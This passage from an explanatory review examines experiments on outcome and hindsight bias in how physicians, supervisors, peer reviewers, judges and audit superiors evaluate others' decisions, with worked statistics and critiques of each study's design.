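Plaum and colleagues tested whether the American results would hold in Europe, where the legal and medical culture is different. They took four of the six American cases, and two Dutch emergency physicians translated them and adapted details such as medication. Of the 191 physicians who took part, 149 worked or were training in emergency medicine, and most of the others were general practitioners or training to be. Each physician read all four cases, each with a randomly assigned good ending (for example, the patient did well the next day), bad ending (for example, the patient developed a pulmonary embolism) or no ending. The physicians rated the care and estimated the probability of a bad outcome, so the experiment measured both outcome bias and hindsight bias.

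| Case | Intended quality of care | Physicians who rated the care adequate (bad / no / good ending) | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome (bad / no / good ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Excellent | No significant difference | 8.0 / 6.6 / 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44 / 84 / 88% | 32.4 / 14.9 / 20.0% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9 / 31 / 43% | 43.5 / 32.1 / 31.5% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5 / 8 / 24% | 62.2 / 49.2 / 38.2% |

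The gap between a good and a bad ending was 44 points for abdominal pain, 34 for trauma and 19 for chest pain, with no significant difference for headache. As in the American study, the effect was weaker at the extremes of quality. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the ending made no significant difference in the headache case because the bad outcome is rare and the physicians recognised this whichever ending they read. The type of complaint doesn't seem to matter much. Banham-Hall and Stevens found a strong effect in their headache case and none in their chest pain case, the opposite of the Dutch result, but their cases described different patients and different care.

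The Dutch results at first seem to contradict those of Gupta and colleagues on whether good or bad outcomes affect judgments more. For abdominal pain, a bad outcome lowered the share who found the care adequate by 40 percentage points, while a good outcome raised it by only 4. For trauma, a bad outcome lowered it by 22 points and a good outcome raised it by 12. Only the chest pain case resembles the American pattern, with a good outcome raising the share by 16 points and a bad outcome lowering it by 3.

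The quality of the care, as judged without knowing the outcome, could explain this. Among physicians not told the outcome, 84% rated the abdominal pain care adequate, so a good outcome could raise that figure by at most 16 points, while a bad one could lower it by up to 84. Only 8% rated the chest pain care adequate, so a good outcome could raise that figure by up to 92 points, while a bad one could lower it by at most 8. As the care gets worse from case to case, the effect of bad outcomes steadily shrinks relative to that of good ones. Good outcomes would therefore matter more on average in a set of cases with enough weak care, and bad outcomes would matter more in a set with mostly decent care.

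The two studies also used different measures. The table shows only how many physicians' ratings fell on each side of the cutoff between inadequate and adequate. If most physicians rate a case just above that cutoff, lowering their ratings by one grade would move many of them across it, but raising the ratings by one grade would not change the count. The 0-to-100 scale in the American survey captures changes in both directions. The chest pain figures are also imprecise. About 64 physicians read each version, so the difference between 5% and 8% is two people.

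Knowing the outcome can make reviewers too lenient as well as too harsh. In the chest pain case, three times as many physicians accepted poor care when told the outcome was good as when told no outcome. A hospital that investigates only bad outcomes would miss this error, and Plaum and colleagues recommend evaluating cases regardless of outcome.

The estimates of likelihood show hindsight bias in the same three cases. In the abdominal pain case, physicians who read that the patient's appendix had burst put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who read no ending. Some increase is reasonable, as in the urn example, and the full increase would be reasonable for a physician whose estimate rested on about four similar patients. For that physician, 15% is equivalent to 0.6 bad outcomes in 4, and adding one more bad outcome gives 1.6 in 5, or 32%. But the participants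 had 13.7 years of clinical experience on average, and abdominal pain is one of the most common reasons for coming to an emergency department. If their estimate had rested on 100 patients, one more bad outcome should have moved it from 15% to 16%.

The verdicts didn't follow the risk estimates closely. In the chest pain case, a bad outcome raised the estimated risk by 13 points but lowered the share of reviewers who found the care adequate by only 3. In the trauma case, it raised the estimate by 11 points and lowered the share by 22. Part of this difference arose because the share had little room to fall in the chest pain case. The difference still suggests that a reviewer's verdict depends on more than how foreseeable the harm now seems, as Baron and Hershey had argued.

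### A survey in which the outcome hardly mattered

Not every experiment with physicians found a large effect. In *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (2002), Arthur Hartz and colleagues at the University of Iowa examined whether courts could replace hired expert witnesses with a survey of ordinary doctors. They condensed each malpractice case to a single page, using three closed cases, one active case and three variations on two of the closed ones. In every case, the patient's symptoms were undisputed, and the defendant had missed the diagnosis or failed to refer the patient to a specialist. The surveyed physicians said whether a referral was called for. Replies came from 219 family physicians and 110 specialists in the community, as well as from academic doctors.

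The share of physicians in favour of a referral changed substantially when Hartz and colleagues altered the patient's symptoms, but barely changed when they altered only what happened to the patient afterwards. They concluded that physicians' judgments depended more on the quality of the care than on the severity of the outcome. They also noted that most physicians thought the doctor had acted adequately in the case of a patient who died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms, while 80% thought the care inadequate in the case of a young woman who survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis. This comparison shows that physicians can judge care adequate even when the patient dies, but it is weaker evidence because the two cases differed in much more than their outcomes.

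The outcome probably mattered so little here because of the question the physicians were asked. A grade such as "below average" has no fixed meaning, so a reviewer can lower it without contradicting any medical belief, whereas family doctors decide every week whether a patient with certain symptoms needs a specialist. Hartz remarks that most physicians think others practise the same way they do, which suggests that they answered from their own routine, and that wouldn't change with one patient's outcome. A less likely explanation is that all the cases described a missed diagnosis that had led to a lawsuit, so the physicians knew something had gone wrong even when the outcome was milder. That was equally true of the anesthesia cases, where severity mattered a great deal.

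Clear-cut cases may be part of the explanation. In the three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of family physicians said they would have made a different referral decision from the defendant's. The two higher figures suggest fairly obvious mistakes, and Gupta and colleagues found smaller effects where the quality of the care was obvious. But physicians split almost evenly on the case at 47%, so if that was one of the two cases the team varied, obvious mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

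Three variations are too few to show whether the question asked explains the difference in results. The obvious test would be to give physicians the same case and ask some of them for a grade and others what they would have done, but none of these studies did this. Until one does, the survey is a reason to doubt that knowing the outcome distorts every kind of medical judgment to the same degree.

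### Experience

Most of these experiments suggest that a hospital wouldn't get less biased reviews by choosing its most senior doctors as reviewers. Consultants in the British study were as affected by the outcome as junior doctors. Years of experience made no difference to the ratings in the Dutch study, and Plaum and colleagues report that the American survey of emergency physicians also found no effect of experience. Gupta and colleagues looked for a small group of especially biased physicians, whom a hospital could in principle keep off its review panels, but found no evidence of one.

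The exception is *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, 2019). Liaw and colleagues surveyed 181 American doctors and medical students, who rated nine decisions on a five-point scale. Six were bets. In one, a friend turns down a certain $10 to bet on a coin flip that pays $15 for heads and nothing for tails. The bet pays $7.50 on average, so taking it is a poor decision whichever way the coin lands. Other versions paid $20 for heads, which makes the bet neutral, or more than $20, which makes it a good one. Each participant rated a winning and a losing version of each bet, and the researchers added up the differences between the paired ratings to get an outcome bias score from −12 to 12.

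The average score was 1.2, and 86 of the 181 participants scored above zero. Medical students averaged 1.8 and attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) averaged 0.6. Liaw and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Doctors may learn over a career not to judge by results, or senior doctors may be more confident, so an outcome shifts their first opinion less. If the second explanation is right, the lower score isn't clearly an advantage, because a confident reviewer would hold on to a mistaken first opinion just as firmly.

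There are several reasons for caution. In the statistical model, people of higher rank showed less bias than others of the same age, while older people showed more bias than others of the same rank. Rank and age normally rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Liaw and colleagues also suspected errors in the age data, because an implausible number of medical students had said they were 56 or over. The model explained only about 8% of the variation in the betting scores. A mistake in the survey also made the winning version of the good bet pay $40 and the losing version $35, although Liaw and colleagues found that this had little impact.

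The medical part of their survey is an even weaker test of outcome bias. It described three patients who each chose a different operation (a pacemaker, the removal of loose abdominal skin or a hip replacement), so participants could rate the decisions differently for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. Scores on the bets and on the medical cases were somewhat correlated (0.38, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so there may be a mild personal tendency towards outcome bias, but it would be hard to use such a weak tendency to choose reviewers.

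All four studies measured experience of treating patients, which differs from experience of reviewing other doctors' care. Someone who has spent years on a disciplinary board may have learned to set the outcome aside or become used to looking for fault. Plaum and colleagues hoped to examine this, but only one of their 191 participants had ever worked with such a board.

### What a short written case leaves out

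Almost all the evidence in this section comes from vignette experiments, in which reviewers read a short written case and the researchers choose its ending at random. Because the ending is random, researchers can conclude that it caused the difference in ratings. The size of the difference in a real review is less certain.

Plaum and colleagues think that vignettes underestimate the bias. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a heart attack can go back through a long real file and find something, such as a slight irregularity on the heart tracing that would have meant little on the day. A one-page vignette has no such details to find. But a long file also includes information that a vignette omits. A reviewer who can see exactly what the doctor asked, measured and considered has less need to guess from the outcome, so the fair part of the outcome effect should shrink. Which effect is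 stronger probably depends on the file.

The participants were also volunteers. Plaum and colleagues invited all 767 emergency physicians in the Netherlands, including trainees, and only about a fifth took part. They completed the questionnaire alone in 20 to 30 minutes, and their answers had no consequences. Members of a hospital committee talk to each other and may know the doctor concerned, which could make them either more careful or more inclined to follow the first person who speaks.

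The experiments also differ from hospital reviews that cover only deaths. In the experiments, some physicians read about a good outcome and others a bad one, so the effect shows up as a difference between groups. A hospital that reviews only deaths has no such comparison. If knowing about the death makes every reviewer a grade harsher, the committee will see consistent verdicts and be unable to tell from them that anything is wrong.

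## What knowing the outcome does to written criticism

Besides giving a grade, most reviewers name errors, explain what they think went wrong and recommend changes. The few experiments on this written criticism provide little evidence that having to give reasons makes reviewers rely less on the outcome.

### Naming the errors

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to look for cognitive biases in other doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Many medical writers blame missed diagnoses on these systematic errors of thinking, such as premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before gathering the information that could overturn it. The physicians were generalists in the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew these terms better than most doctors.

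Each physician read eight ambiguous cases and picked the biases they saw in each from a list. The ending implied that the diagnosis was correct in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. Physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases between 73% and 125% more often in the cases with a wrong diagnosis.

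According to a summary by Sherbino and Frank in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109* (Sherbino also worked on the study), 8% of reviewers thought there had been a diagnostic error when the ending fitted the diagnosis, compared with 60% when it didn't. Some of that difference may be a matter of definition, because some people call any wrong diagnosis a diagnostic error, however sound the reasoning. Definition less easily explains why reviewers also listed more cognitive biases when the ending didn't fit, since a cognitive bias is supposed to be a fault in the reasoning, and the reasoning was the same in both cases.

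The physicians also disagreed almost completely about which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which compares how often reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The values in this study ran from 0.000 to 0.044. If two reviewers each find premature closure in 30% of cases, then by chance alone both would find it in 9% of cases and neither would in 49%, so they would agree 58% of the time. A kappa of 0.044 would raise that to just under 60%.

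Knowing about the bad outcome seems to have convinced the physicians that something was wrong without helping them identify what. If it had helped them spot a real flaw, they should have converged on it. Adding more reviewers would average out their disagreements but not the effect of knowing the outcome, because it pushed them all in the same direction.

Sherbino and Frank list the study's weaknesses, including the small sample, cases that may have lacked detail and the absence of clear definitions of the biases. The lack of definitions is a real difficulty, since even whether *premature closure* is a bias is disputed. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* argues that it is only a consequence of physicians' confidence in an early diagnosis. Vague definitions could explain much of the disagreement, but they don't by themselves explain why the lists doubled in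 length, because the definitions were equally vague for both endings.

*Why do we love to hate ourselves?* (2017), a letter responding to an editorial about the study, names an assumption that may explain the longer lists. The "hypothesis of special cause" is that thinking that led to a bad result must have been different in kind from thinking that led to a good one.

A bad outcome is some evidence of flawed thinking when the reviewer can't see the thinking itself. In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, software looked for signs of mental shortcuts in the work of pathologists and trainees. It found at least one in 51.2% of the cases they got wrong and 21.0% of those they got right. Someone who knew only that a diagnosis was wrong would have good reason to suspect a shortcut, since the software found them about 2.4 times as often in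 wrong cases as in right ones. The physicians in the study by Zwaan and colleagues roughly doubled their lists of biases, a similar ratio, but they could see the doctor's workup. They may have been using a sensible rule where it no longer applied, as Baron and Hershey suggested of their own participants.

In the pathology study, a shortcut also counted as a "heuristic" when the diagnosis was right and a "bias" when it was wrong. If physicians use the words the same way, some of the extra biases they list after wrong diagnoses reflect vocabulary and not a changed view of the reasoning. The physicians would then be less mistaken, but their lists would be no more useful as error annotations, because the same step would still get a different label depending on how the case ended.

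These results cast doubt on a common kind of research. Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, searched 30 real emergency cases, all diagnostic failures, for biases and other causes of error. They chose real cases partly because experiments seem to distort the context in which doctors make diagnoses, which is a fair concern. But physicians in the experiment found nearly two biases per case even when the diagnosis was right, so the number found in failures means little without a comparison with successes.

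### What supervisors wrote

Choosing from a list restricts what critics can say, but the supervisors in the experiment by van Sassen and colleagues wrote their comments freely. The pneumonia case was one of six, and in each the resident settled on one of two probable diagnoses without considering or testing for the other.

The 62 supervisors, nearly all general practitioners, had practised for an average of 19.5 years and supervised for an average of 7.9. They did the exercise at a training seminar without knowing its purpose. Each read three cases that ended well and three that ended badly. They scored the resident from 1 to 10, wrote points of criticism and praise, and then scored the resident again without looking back at the first score. Van Sassen and a colleague split the comments into single ideas and counted them.

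| Average per case | Bad ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 5.25 | 6.26 |
| Points of criticism | 2.35 | 1.80 |
| Points of praise | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Share of all points that concerned process | 98% | 96% |

Supervisors wrote about 31% more criticism after a bad outcome but the same amount of praise. The form had prompts for both, which may have helped keep the praise steady.

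The supervisors' scores did not change after they wrote comments, and the gap in scores between good and bad outcomes stayed the same, even though writing might have drawn their attention back to the resident's reasoning. This is a weak test of whether giving reasons reduces outcome bias, because the supervisors still knew the outcome and may have remembered their first score. It shows, however, that a score and a written critique from the same reviewer are not independent checks on each other.

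The resident also made an error in the cases that ended well, and a supervisor who doesn't mention the failure to test for a clot because the patient recovered has left out a criticism the resident needed. The extra criticism of residents whose patients came to harm, about half a point per case, is therefore not necessarily unfair. It could consist of supervisors noticing a real omission, or of complaints they would not otherwise have thought worth making. Van Sassen and colleagues didn't classify comments by whether they named the missed alternative, so we can't tell which from their counts. We also can't tell whether the good endings suppressed criticism or the bad ones added to it, because no supervisor read a case without an ending.

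An experiment on peer review comes closer to an answer because the researchers knew which errors were in the paper. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that a team led by the surgeon Seth Leopold sent more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals a paper about an invented trial of antibiotics. In one version a treatment worked better, and in the other there was no clear difference. Both versions contained the same five deliberate mistakes in the same places. Reviewers who read the no-difference version were at least twice as likely to catch at least one mistake, and they gave lower marks to the methods section, even though its wording was identical in both versions.

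These reviewers were judging research, and a disappointing trial is not much like an injured patient. Still, the mistakes were real, so in this setting at least, a good outcome made reviewers miss errors. To learn whether a bad outcome also makes reviewers invent errors, researchers using planted mistakes would also have to count false alarms.

### Criticism that reads as criticism of process

Supervisors hardly wrote about the outcome, though one might expect them to if it influenced their comments. On average, 97% of all comments and 99% of points of criticism concerned process. Van Sassen and colleagues counted a comment as being about the outcome if it specifically addressed the result or clearly had the result as its main focus, and they counted everything else as process. Under this rule, "you should have ruled out a clot" is a comment on process because it names a step that the resident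 left out. A reader could not tell from its wording whether the supervisor would have written it if the patient had recovered.

Other features of the text are no better as clues. Whichever ending they had read, supervisors used polite or hedged language in half of their negative feedback, and their criticism was about equally specific. The amount of criticism did change, but a reader with only one critique of a case can't know how much the same supervisor would have written after the other ending.

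Deleting every comment that mentions the outcome would probably remove little of the bias from critiques meant for training data. Van Sassen and colleagues didn't test this, so it is an inference from their averages. A case with a bad ending and a case with a good one together drew an average of 4.15 points of criticism, of which about 1%, or 0.04, concerned the outcome. Even if all of those came from the case with the bad ending, deleting them would shrink the gap between the two cases only from 0.55 points to 0.51. It also wouldn't change the scores.

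The 1% figure is uncertain because, in a trial round, the two coders agreed only moderately about which comments concerned the outcome (kappa 0.52, plausible range 0.21 to 0.83). These supervisors had also been trained in giving feedback, and reviewers without that training may mention outcomes more often. But the conclusion would hold even if 5% of the criticism concerned the outcome and all of it followed bad endings, because deleting it would still leave a gap of about 0.34.

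A small study of psychiatric cases suggests how an outcome can shape criticism without being mentioned in it. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) held focus groups with doctors in the north-west of England and north Wales. Each group discussed a case based on a published investigation into a homicide, first considering the patient's risk and how to manage it without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, the facilitators revealed that the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had been involved in no incident.

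The doctors changed their account of the case but not the management plans they favoured. Those who learned of a homicide began to point to a letter's passages about risk to others, which they had paid less attention to when they first read it. Those who learned of a suicide talked about how hard it is to judge the risk to others and how sensitive they had been to it. Those who learned that nothing had happened thought much better of the original management plan than they had a few minutes earlier. The doctors also built stories to explain the outcome they had heard.

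Every passage the homicide groups picked out was in the letter. A written critique built on those passages would cite only facts available at the time and would look like a careful review of the process. The outcome would have influenced only which facts the critique included. Fischhoff's students similarly gave the British officers' caution more weight after reading that the British had won.

The doctors in the focus groups kept their plans the same, which fits the Iowa survey, where the outcome barely affected physicians' views on referral. However, they had already stated those plans in front of colleagues, which gave them a reason not to change them. The results are also preliminary and come from a short abstract with a sample of only ten, so they are better evidence of how knowing the outcome can affect criticism than of how often this happens.

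Official reports don't always give enough reasoning for a reader to check for outcome or hindsight bias. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* found that seven inquiries had judged a homicide predictable but not preventable and had not explained why. None of the inquiries examined made clear what legal standard of proof, if any, they had applied.

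### Whether bad endings teach more

Van Sassen and colleagues argue that the extra criticism may still help residents learn, because specific feedback is generally more useful than generic feedback and the criticism was much more specific than the praise. About 88% of the critical points described in some detail what had gone wrong, while only 44% of the positive points were that specific. The other positive points were remarks like "good job". Van Sassen and colleagues also cite a theory that people who are concerned with avoiding mistakes are motivated more by criticism than by praise.

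Their data support part of this argument. Applying those percentages to the number of comments gives about 3.1 specific points per case after a bad outcome and 2.6 after a good one. A resident whose patient was harmed would therefore get nearly a fifth more specific feedback, and almost all of the increase would be criticism. The extra points are a benefit if they are correct, and the peer-review experiment shows that reviewers can miss correct criticisms when they like the result.

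The outcome didn't make the comments themselves more specific, though. Critical comments were specific because they were critical, and a supervisor who wrote as much criticism after a recovery would presumably have been just as helpful. Van Sassen and colleagues write that their study proves that knowing the outcome improves specific feedback on process. It can't prove that, because every supervisor knew an outcome. The study compared good outcomes with bad ones, and supervisors who didn't know the outcome might have written the most useful comments of all, or the least useful.

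More criticism is better only if it is accurate. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, which concerns the discussions that follow simulated emergencies, warns that people who know how a scenario ends may oversimplify why things happened and offer unfounded causes. Learners may then leave confused, without having explored what they needed to learn. The warning applies especially to instructors who have run the same scenario many times. Van Sassen and colleagues did not measure whether the comments were accurate or what residents learned from them. They acknowledge that lower scores and more criticism could hinder learning by provoking insecurity or fear, and they recommend separating the score from the written comments so that residents can learn from the comments without being harmed by the score.

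### What reviewers recommend

The outcome of an incident can change what a review recommends without much changing how many recommendations it makes. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. They were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each person read one incident that ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, with the endings rotated among the incidents. They then chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

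Participants chose an average of 3.8 recommendations after little or no harm and 4.0 after a death. The total rose from 808 to 851. Punitive recommendations rose from 42 to 67, while the six other kinds together rose by only 18. The evidence for a change in the overall mix is weaker than these counts suggest. When Lea and colleagues scored each set of recommendations by how far it aimed at the system rather than at individuals, the difference between death and little or no harm fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

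Participants also held staff more responsible after a death, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They rated the incidents as no more avoidable, so the harsher judgment can't have come from a belief that the deaths were easier to prevent. They rated avoidability at around 4 out of 5 for every outcome. Lea and colleagues think these ratings may also reflect hindsight bias, since all the participants knew that an incident had occurred.

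The experts blamed staff less than the public did, but a death still made some of them more punitive. Ten of the 41 chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with six after little or no harm.

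## Experiments with auditors and those who evaluate them

An auditor checks a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. A *misstatement* is anything wrong in those statements, whether through error or fraud, and is *material* if it is large enough to matter to investors. Auditing standards require *professional skepticism*, which means keeping a questioning mind, assessing the evidence critically and following up what doesn't fit. Joseph Brazel, an accounting professor who has led several experiments on the subject, describes skepticism in NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* as having "the smarts to identify red flags, and the guts to investigate them".

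An audit can turn out badly in two ways. An auditor may approve the accounts of a company that later collapses or turns out to have committed fraud. Judges, jurors or other auditors then decide whether the audit was careless, and knowing the outcome makes them harsher on an auditor who investigated too little. A junior auditor may also look into a genuine warning sign, go over budget, annoy the client and find nothing wrong. Knowing this outcome may make the supervisor grade the junior more harshly, even if the junior investigated only as much as the evidence called for.

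### Companies that failed after a clean opinion

*Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality* (Duh and Lin, 2010) reports an experiment with 42 judges in Taiwan, where professional judges decide cases without a jury. The judges read about a maker of electronic toys. Its biggest customer was short of cash and paying 60 to 90 days late, its agreement with its union was about to expire, and the US Congress was considering a safety law that could force it to redesign its main products. The good news included a fast-growing market and suppliers who trusted the company to pay. The auditors weighed all this, questioned the managers and the company's lawyer, and gave a clean opinion with no warning that the company might not survive.

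Half of the judges rated the audit at that point. The other half first read that the customer had gone bankrupt, the union had decided to strike and the law had passed. They also read that the toy company had then gone bankrupt and that its investors were suing the auditors. On a scale from 1 to 7, judges who read no ending gave the audit an average rating of 3.74, and those who read the ending gave it 2.91. The evidence for a difference is not strong, since one standard test gives *p* = 0.044 and another gives 0.082.

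Duh and Lin then split the judges at the median experience, about eight and a half years.

| Judges | No ending | Bankruptcy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (21) | 4.36 | 2.90 | 1.46 |
| More experienced (21) | 3.05 | 2.91 | 0.14 |

They conclude that experience protects judges from hindsight bias. But the experienced judges who weren't told the outcome rated the audit almost as low as the judges who knew about the bankruptcy. Audits usually reach a court only after a company has failed, so an experienced judge may assume a failure even when none is mentioned. The emergency physicians in the survey by Gupta and colleagues may have made a similar assumption. If so, experience removed the measured outcome effect without making the verdicts any fairer. Each average comes from only 10 or 11 judges, too few to determine which explanation is right.

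Duh and Lin also summarise earlier American experiments. In 1993 Anderson, Lowe and Reckers compared 65 judges with 58 auditors from the six largest accounting firms. The judges rated the decisions of the auditor under review lower than the 58 auditors did, but knowing the outcome affected both groups. This experiment is the closest of these to peer review, and it suggests that doing the same job doesn't protect a reviewer from being influenced by the outcome.

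Kadous (2001) gave 216 jurors a case, varying whether they learned that the financial statements had been wrong and whether the auditor had consulted an expert. Jurors held the auditor more liable when they knew the statements were wrong, but they still considered the quality of the auditor's work, assigning more liability when the auditor had consulted nobody. Other experiments with judges, jurors and law students tested instructions and changes of perspective as remedies for such bias.

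These ratings are not court verdicts, which depend on much else. Mark Peecher, who co-authored a study of lawyers who litigate audit cases, says that "a squeaky-clean audit doesn't guarantee you're going to avoid litigation" (Gies College of Business, 2024). He adds that many other factors can affect the result and come into focus as the lawyers prepare for trial.

#### Reverse outcome bias

A bad outcome can be fair evidence of a careless audit. In *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, Peecher and Piercey (2008) therefore asked whether people who learn of a bad outcome change their minds too much or too little. They compared each person's judgment of negligence with the one Bayes' rule would give from that person's own prior beliefs.

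Suppose a juror believes that a fraud missed by the audit comes to light three times as often after a negligent audit as after a careful one. If the juror initially puts the chance of negligence at 5%, news of a fraud should raise it to 14%. A juror who goes to 30% shows outcome bias. Suppose instead that the evidence against the auditor was already strong, and the juror started at 70%. The news should raise that to 88%. A juror who goes only to 78% judges the auditor more harshly than before, but less harshly than the news warrants, which Peecher and Piercey call *reverse outcome bias*.

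They predicted both errors from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. As predicted, people overreacted to a bad outcome when they believed negligence was fairly unlikely, and underreacted when they believed it was fairly likely. The pattern appeared in both detailed and abstract cases, and in foresight as well as hindsight, so it probably has more to do with how people handle probabilities than with knowing the outcome.

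This complicates any attempt to correct reviewers. A correction that simply made them react less to outcomes would improve their judgment of auditors who were probably careful but worsen their judgment of auditors who were probably negligent. The physician experiments had no such benchmark, so some reviewers in those experiments may have reacted too little to a bad outcome when the care was clearly poor.

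The benchmark, however, tests only whether people's verdicts are consistent with their own beliefs, not whether those beliefs are right. A juror who thinks, in hindsight, that any careful auditor would have spotted the fraud could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still judge the auditor unfairly.

### Justified investigations that found nothing

Most warning signs in an audit have innocent explanations. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer use the term "costly skepticism" for skepticism that was appropriate at the time, cost something and found no misstatement. An earlier version of the paper cites a study of 160 sampling tests from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the tests found no misstatement. Supervisors therefore often have to evaluate good work that found nothing wrong.

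In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) had superiors on audit teams evaluate a staff member who had investigated an issue. The staff member's judgments and actions were the same in every version, and only the result differed. The superiors rated the staff member lower when the investigation found no misstatement. According to *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, supervisors discouraged skepticism that didn't uncover a misstatement even when they acknowledged that it was appropriate. The lower ratings are therefore hard to explain as fair inference, because these supervisors weren't taking the result as a sign that the investigation had been a mistake.

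In a case that Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer adapted from the 2016 experiment, a junior auditor auditing a manufacturing company notices that one division's reported sales don't fit its non-financial measures, such as the number of customers or employees. The junior investigates, which takes the audit over budget and strains relations with the client's managers. The junior learns that the division has moved some of its operations overseas and, after further tests, concludes that the sales figure is right.

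In the 2016 experiment, staff who consulted their superiors during the investigation got better ratings, but consulting didn't remove the ratings gap between those who found a misstatement and those who didn't. Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, add that the gap persisted even when the evaluators had approved the investigation themselves.

Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found the same effect in three further studies and tried to reduce it. An investigation usually takes an audit over budget, so a supervisor might be holding the extra hours against the junior without considering the reason for them. In the audit's budget file, the researchers therefore formally attributed the overrun to the junior's skeptical work, but this didn't reduce the effect.

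#### A reward or a penalty?

Both papers describe the lower rating as a penalty, but comparing a junior who found a misstatement with one who found nothing can't show whether supervisors reward success or punish failure. Suppose the two juniors score 4 and 2 out of 5. If a colleague who ignored the warning sign would also have scored 2, investigating could raise a junior's rating but not lower it. If that colleague would have scored 3, investigating could do either.

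In *Reexamining the Outcome Effect*, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues (2020) report two experiments with practising auditors that separated the effects of the decision to investigate, the result of the investigation and the budget overrun. As in the earlier work, juniors who found a misstatement got higher ratings than those who didn't. But Marshall and colleagues found that supervisors rewarded the successful juniors without penalising the others, even for going over budget. The researchers conclude that auditors benefit from acting sceptically.

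This result challenges the earlier interpretation but not the outcome effect itself, since the same conduct still earned different grades. The difference could still hurt a junior who investigates and finds nothing, because audit firms combine each auditor's ratings over the year and rank auditors at the same level against each other to decide on raises and promotions. A bonus for one junior can therefore push another down the list. But if Marshall and colleagues are right, a junior who investigates and finds nothing is rated no worse than one who doesn't investigate. Their design is better suited to this question than a comparison of the two results alone. The 2016 finding has been replicated more often, but those studies replicated the gap in grades, which both sides accept.

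### Whether a supervisor may count the cost

Supervisors have legitimate reasons to care about cost and client relations. Audit firms have duties to the public but are also private businesses, and *Performance evaluations in audit firms* notes that they have an interest in using their staff's time efficiently. Clients often don't pay for overruns, so the firm absorbs them. The American Accounting Association's *Can Being Too Skeptical Hurt Auditor–Client Relationships?* warns that more skepticism than a client expects can irritate the client and damage cooperation.

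A supervisor can therefore fairly mark down a junior who spends three days on a question that a phone call would have settled, or who pursues an inconsistency too small to matter. Whatever the investigation finds, these are poor decisions given what the junior knew at the time.

An investigation uses up time and goodwill even when it succeeds. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* explains that superiors tend to see this as a normal part of the audit if the work uncovers a misstatement. A supervisor who excuses 20 extra hours after a discovery but objects to them when nothing turns up is judging the work by its result rather than by the time it took.

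To judge the cost fairly, a supervisor would compare it with what the investigation could have been expected to save. Suppose 20 hours of work cost the firm $3,000, and there is a 5% chance of finding a misstatement that would cost the firm $200,000 if missed. The expected saving is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, so the investigation is worth doing. But a supervisor who grades by results would mark down this good decision 19 times out of 20, because the investigation would find nothing.

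A better argument for considering results is that a firm gains more from an investigation that finds something, and it may choose to share that gain with the junior auditor, much as it might pay a commission on a sale. Supervisors also can't watch everything a junior does, and rewarding discoveries may encourage careful work that nobody would otherwise notice. These are reasonable grounds for a bonus, but the resulting grade partly reflects luck, so it will mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of the junior's judgment.

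Cost doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Explaining the overrun in the budget file made no difference, and Marshall and colleagues found that juniors who turned up nothing weren't penalized for overruns. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* also reports that costly skepticism went unrewarded when the client's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit, was likely to shield the team from overruns and strained relations.

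Hindsight may contribute. The same paper surveyed 127 auditors, nearly all of whom had evaluated subordinates, about the junior who had investigated the mismatched sales figures and found nothing wrong. They rated the junior's skepticism from −5 (not skeptical enough) to 5 (overly skeptical), with 0 meaning appropriate. The average rating was 1.05, so on average they thought the junior had been slightly too skeptical. Nobody in the survey read a version in which the junior found a misstatement, so it can't show whether the result influenced this opinion.

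### How juniors respond

Brazel and colleagues found in 2016 that auditors expect their superiors to be influenced by the outcome when they evaluate skeptical work. If juniors believe this, whether to investigate becomes partly a question about their own careers. Suppose that, compared with ignoring a warning sign, finding a misstatement raises a junior's rating by *a* points and finding nothing lowers it by *b* points. If *p* is the chance of finding a misstatement, investigating raises the expected rating only when

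$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

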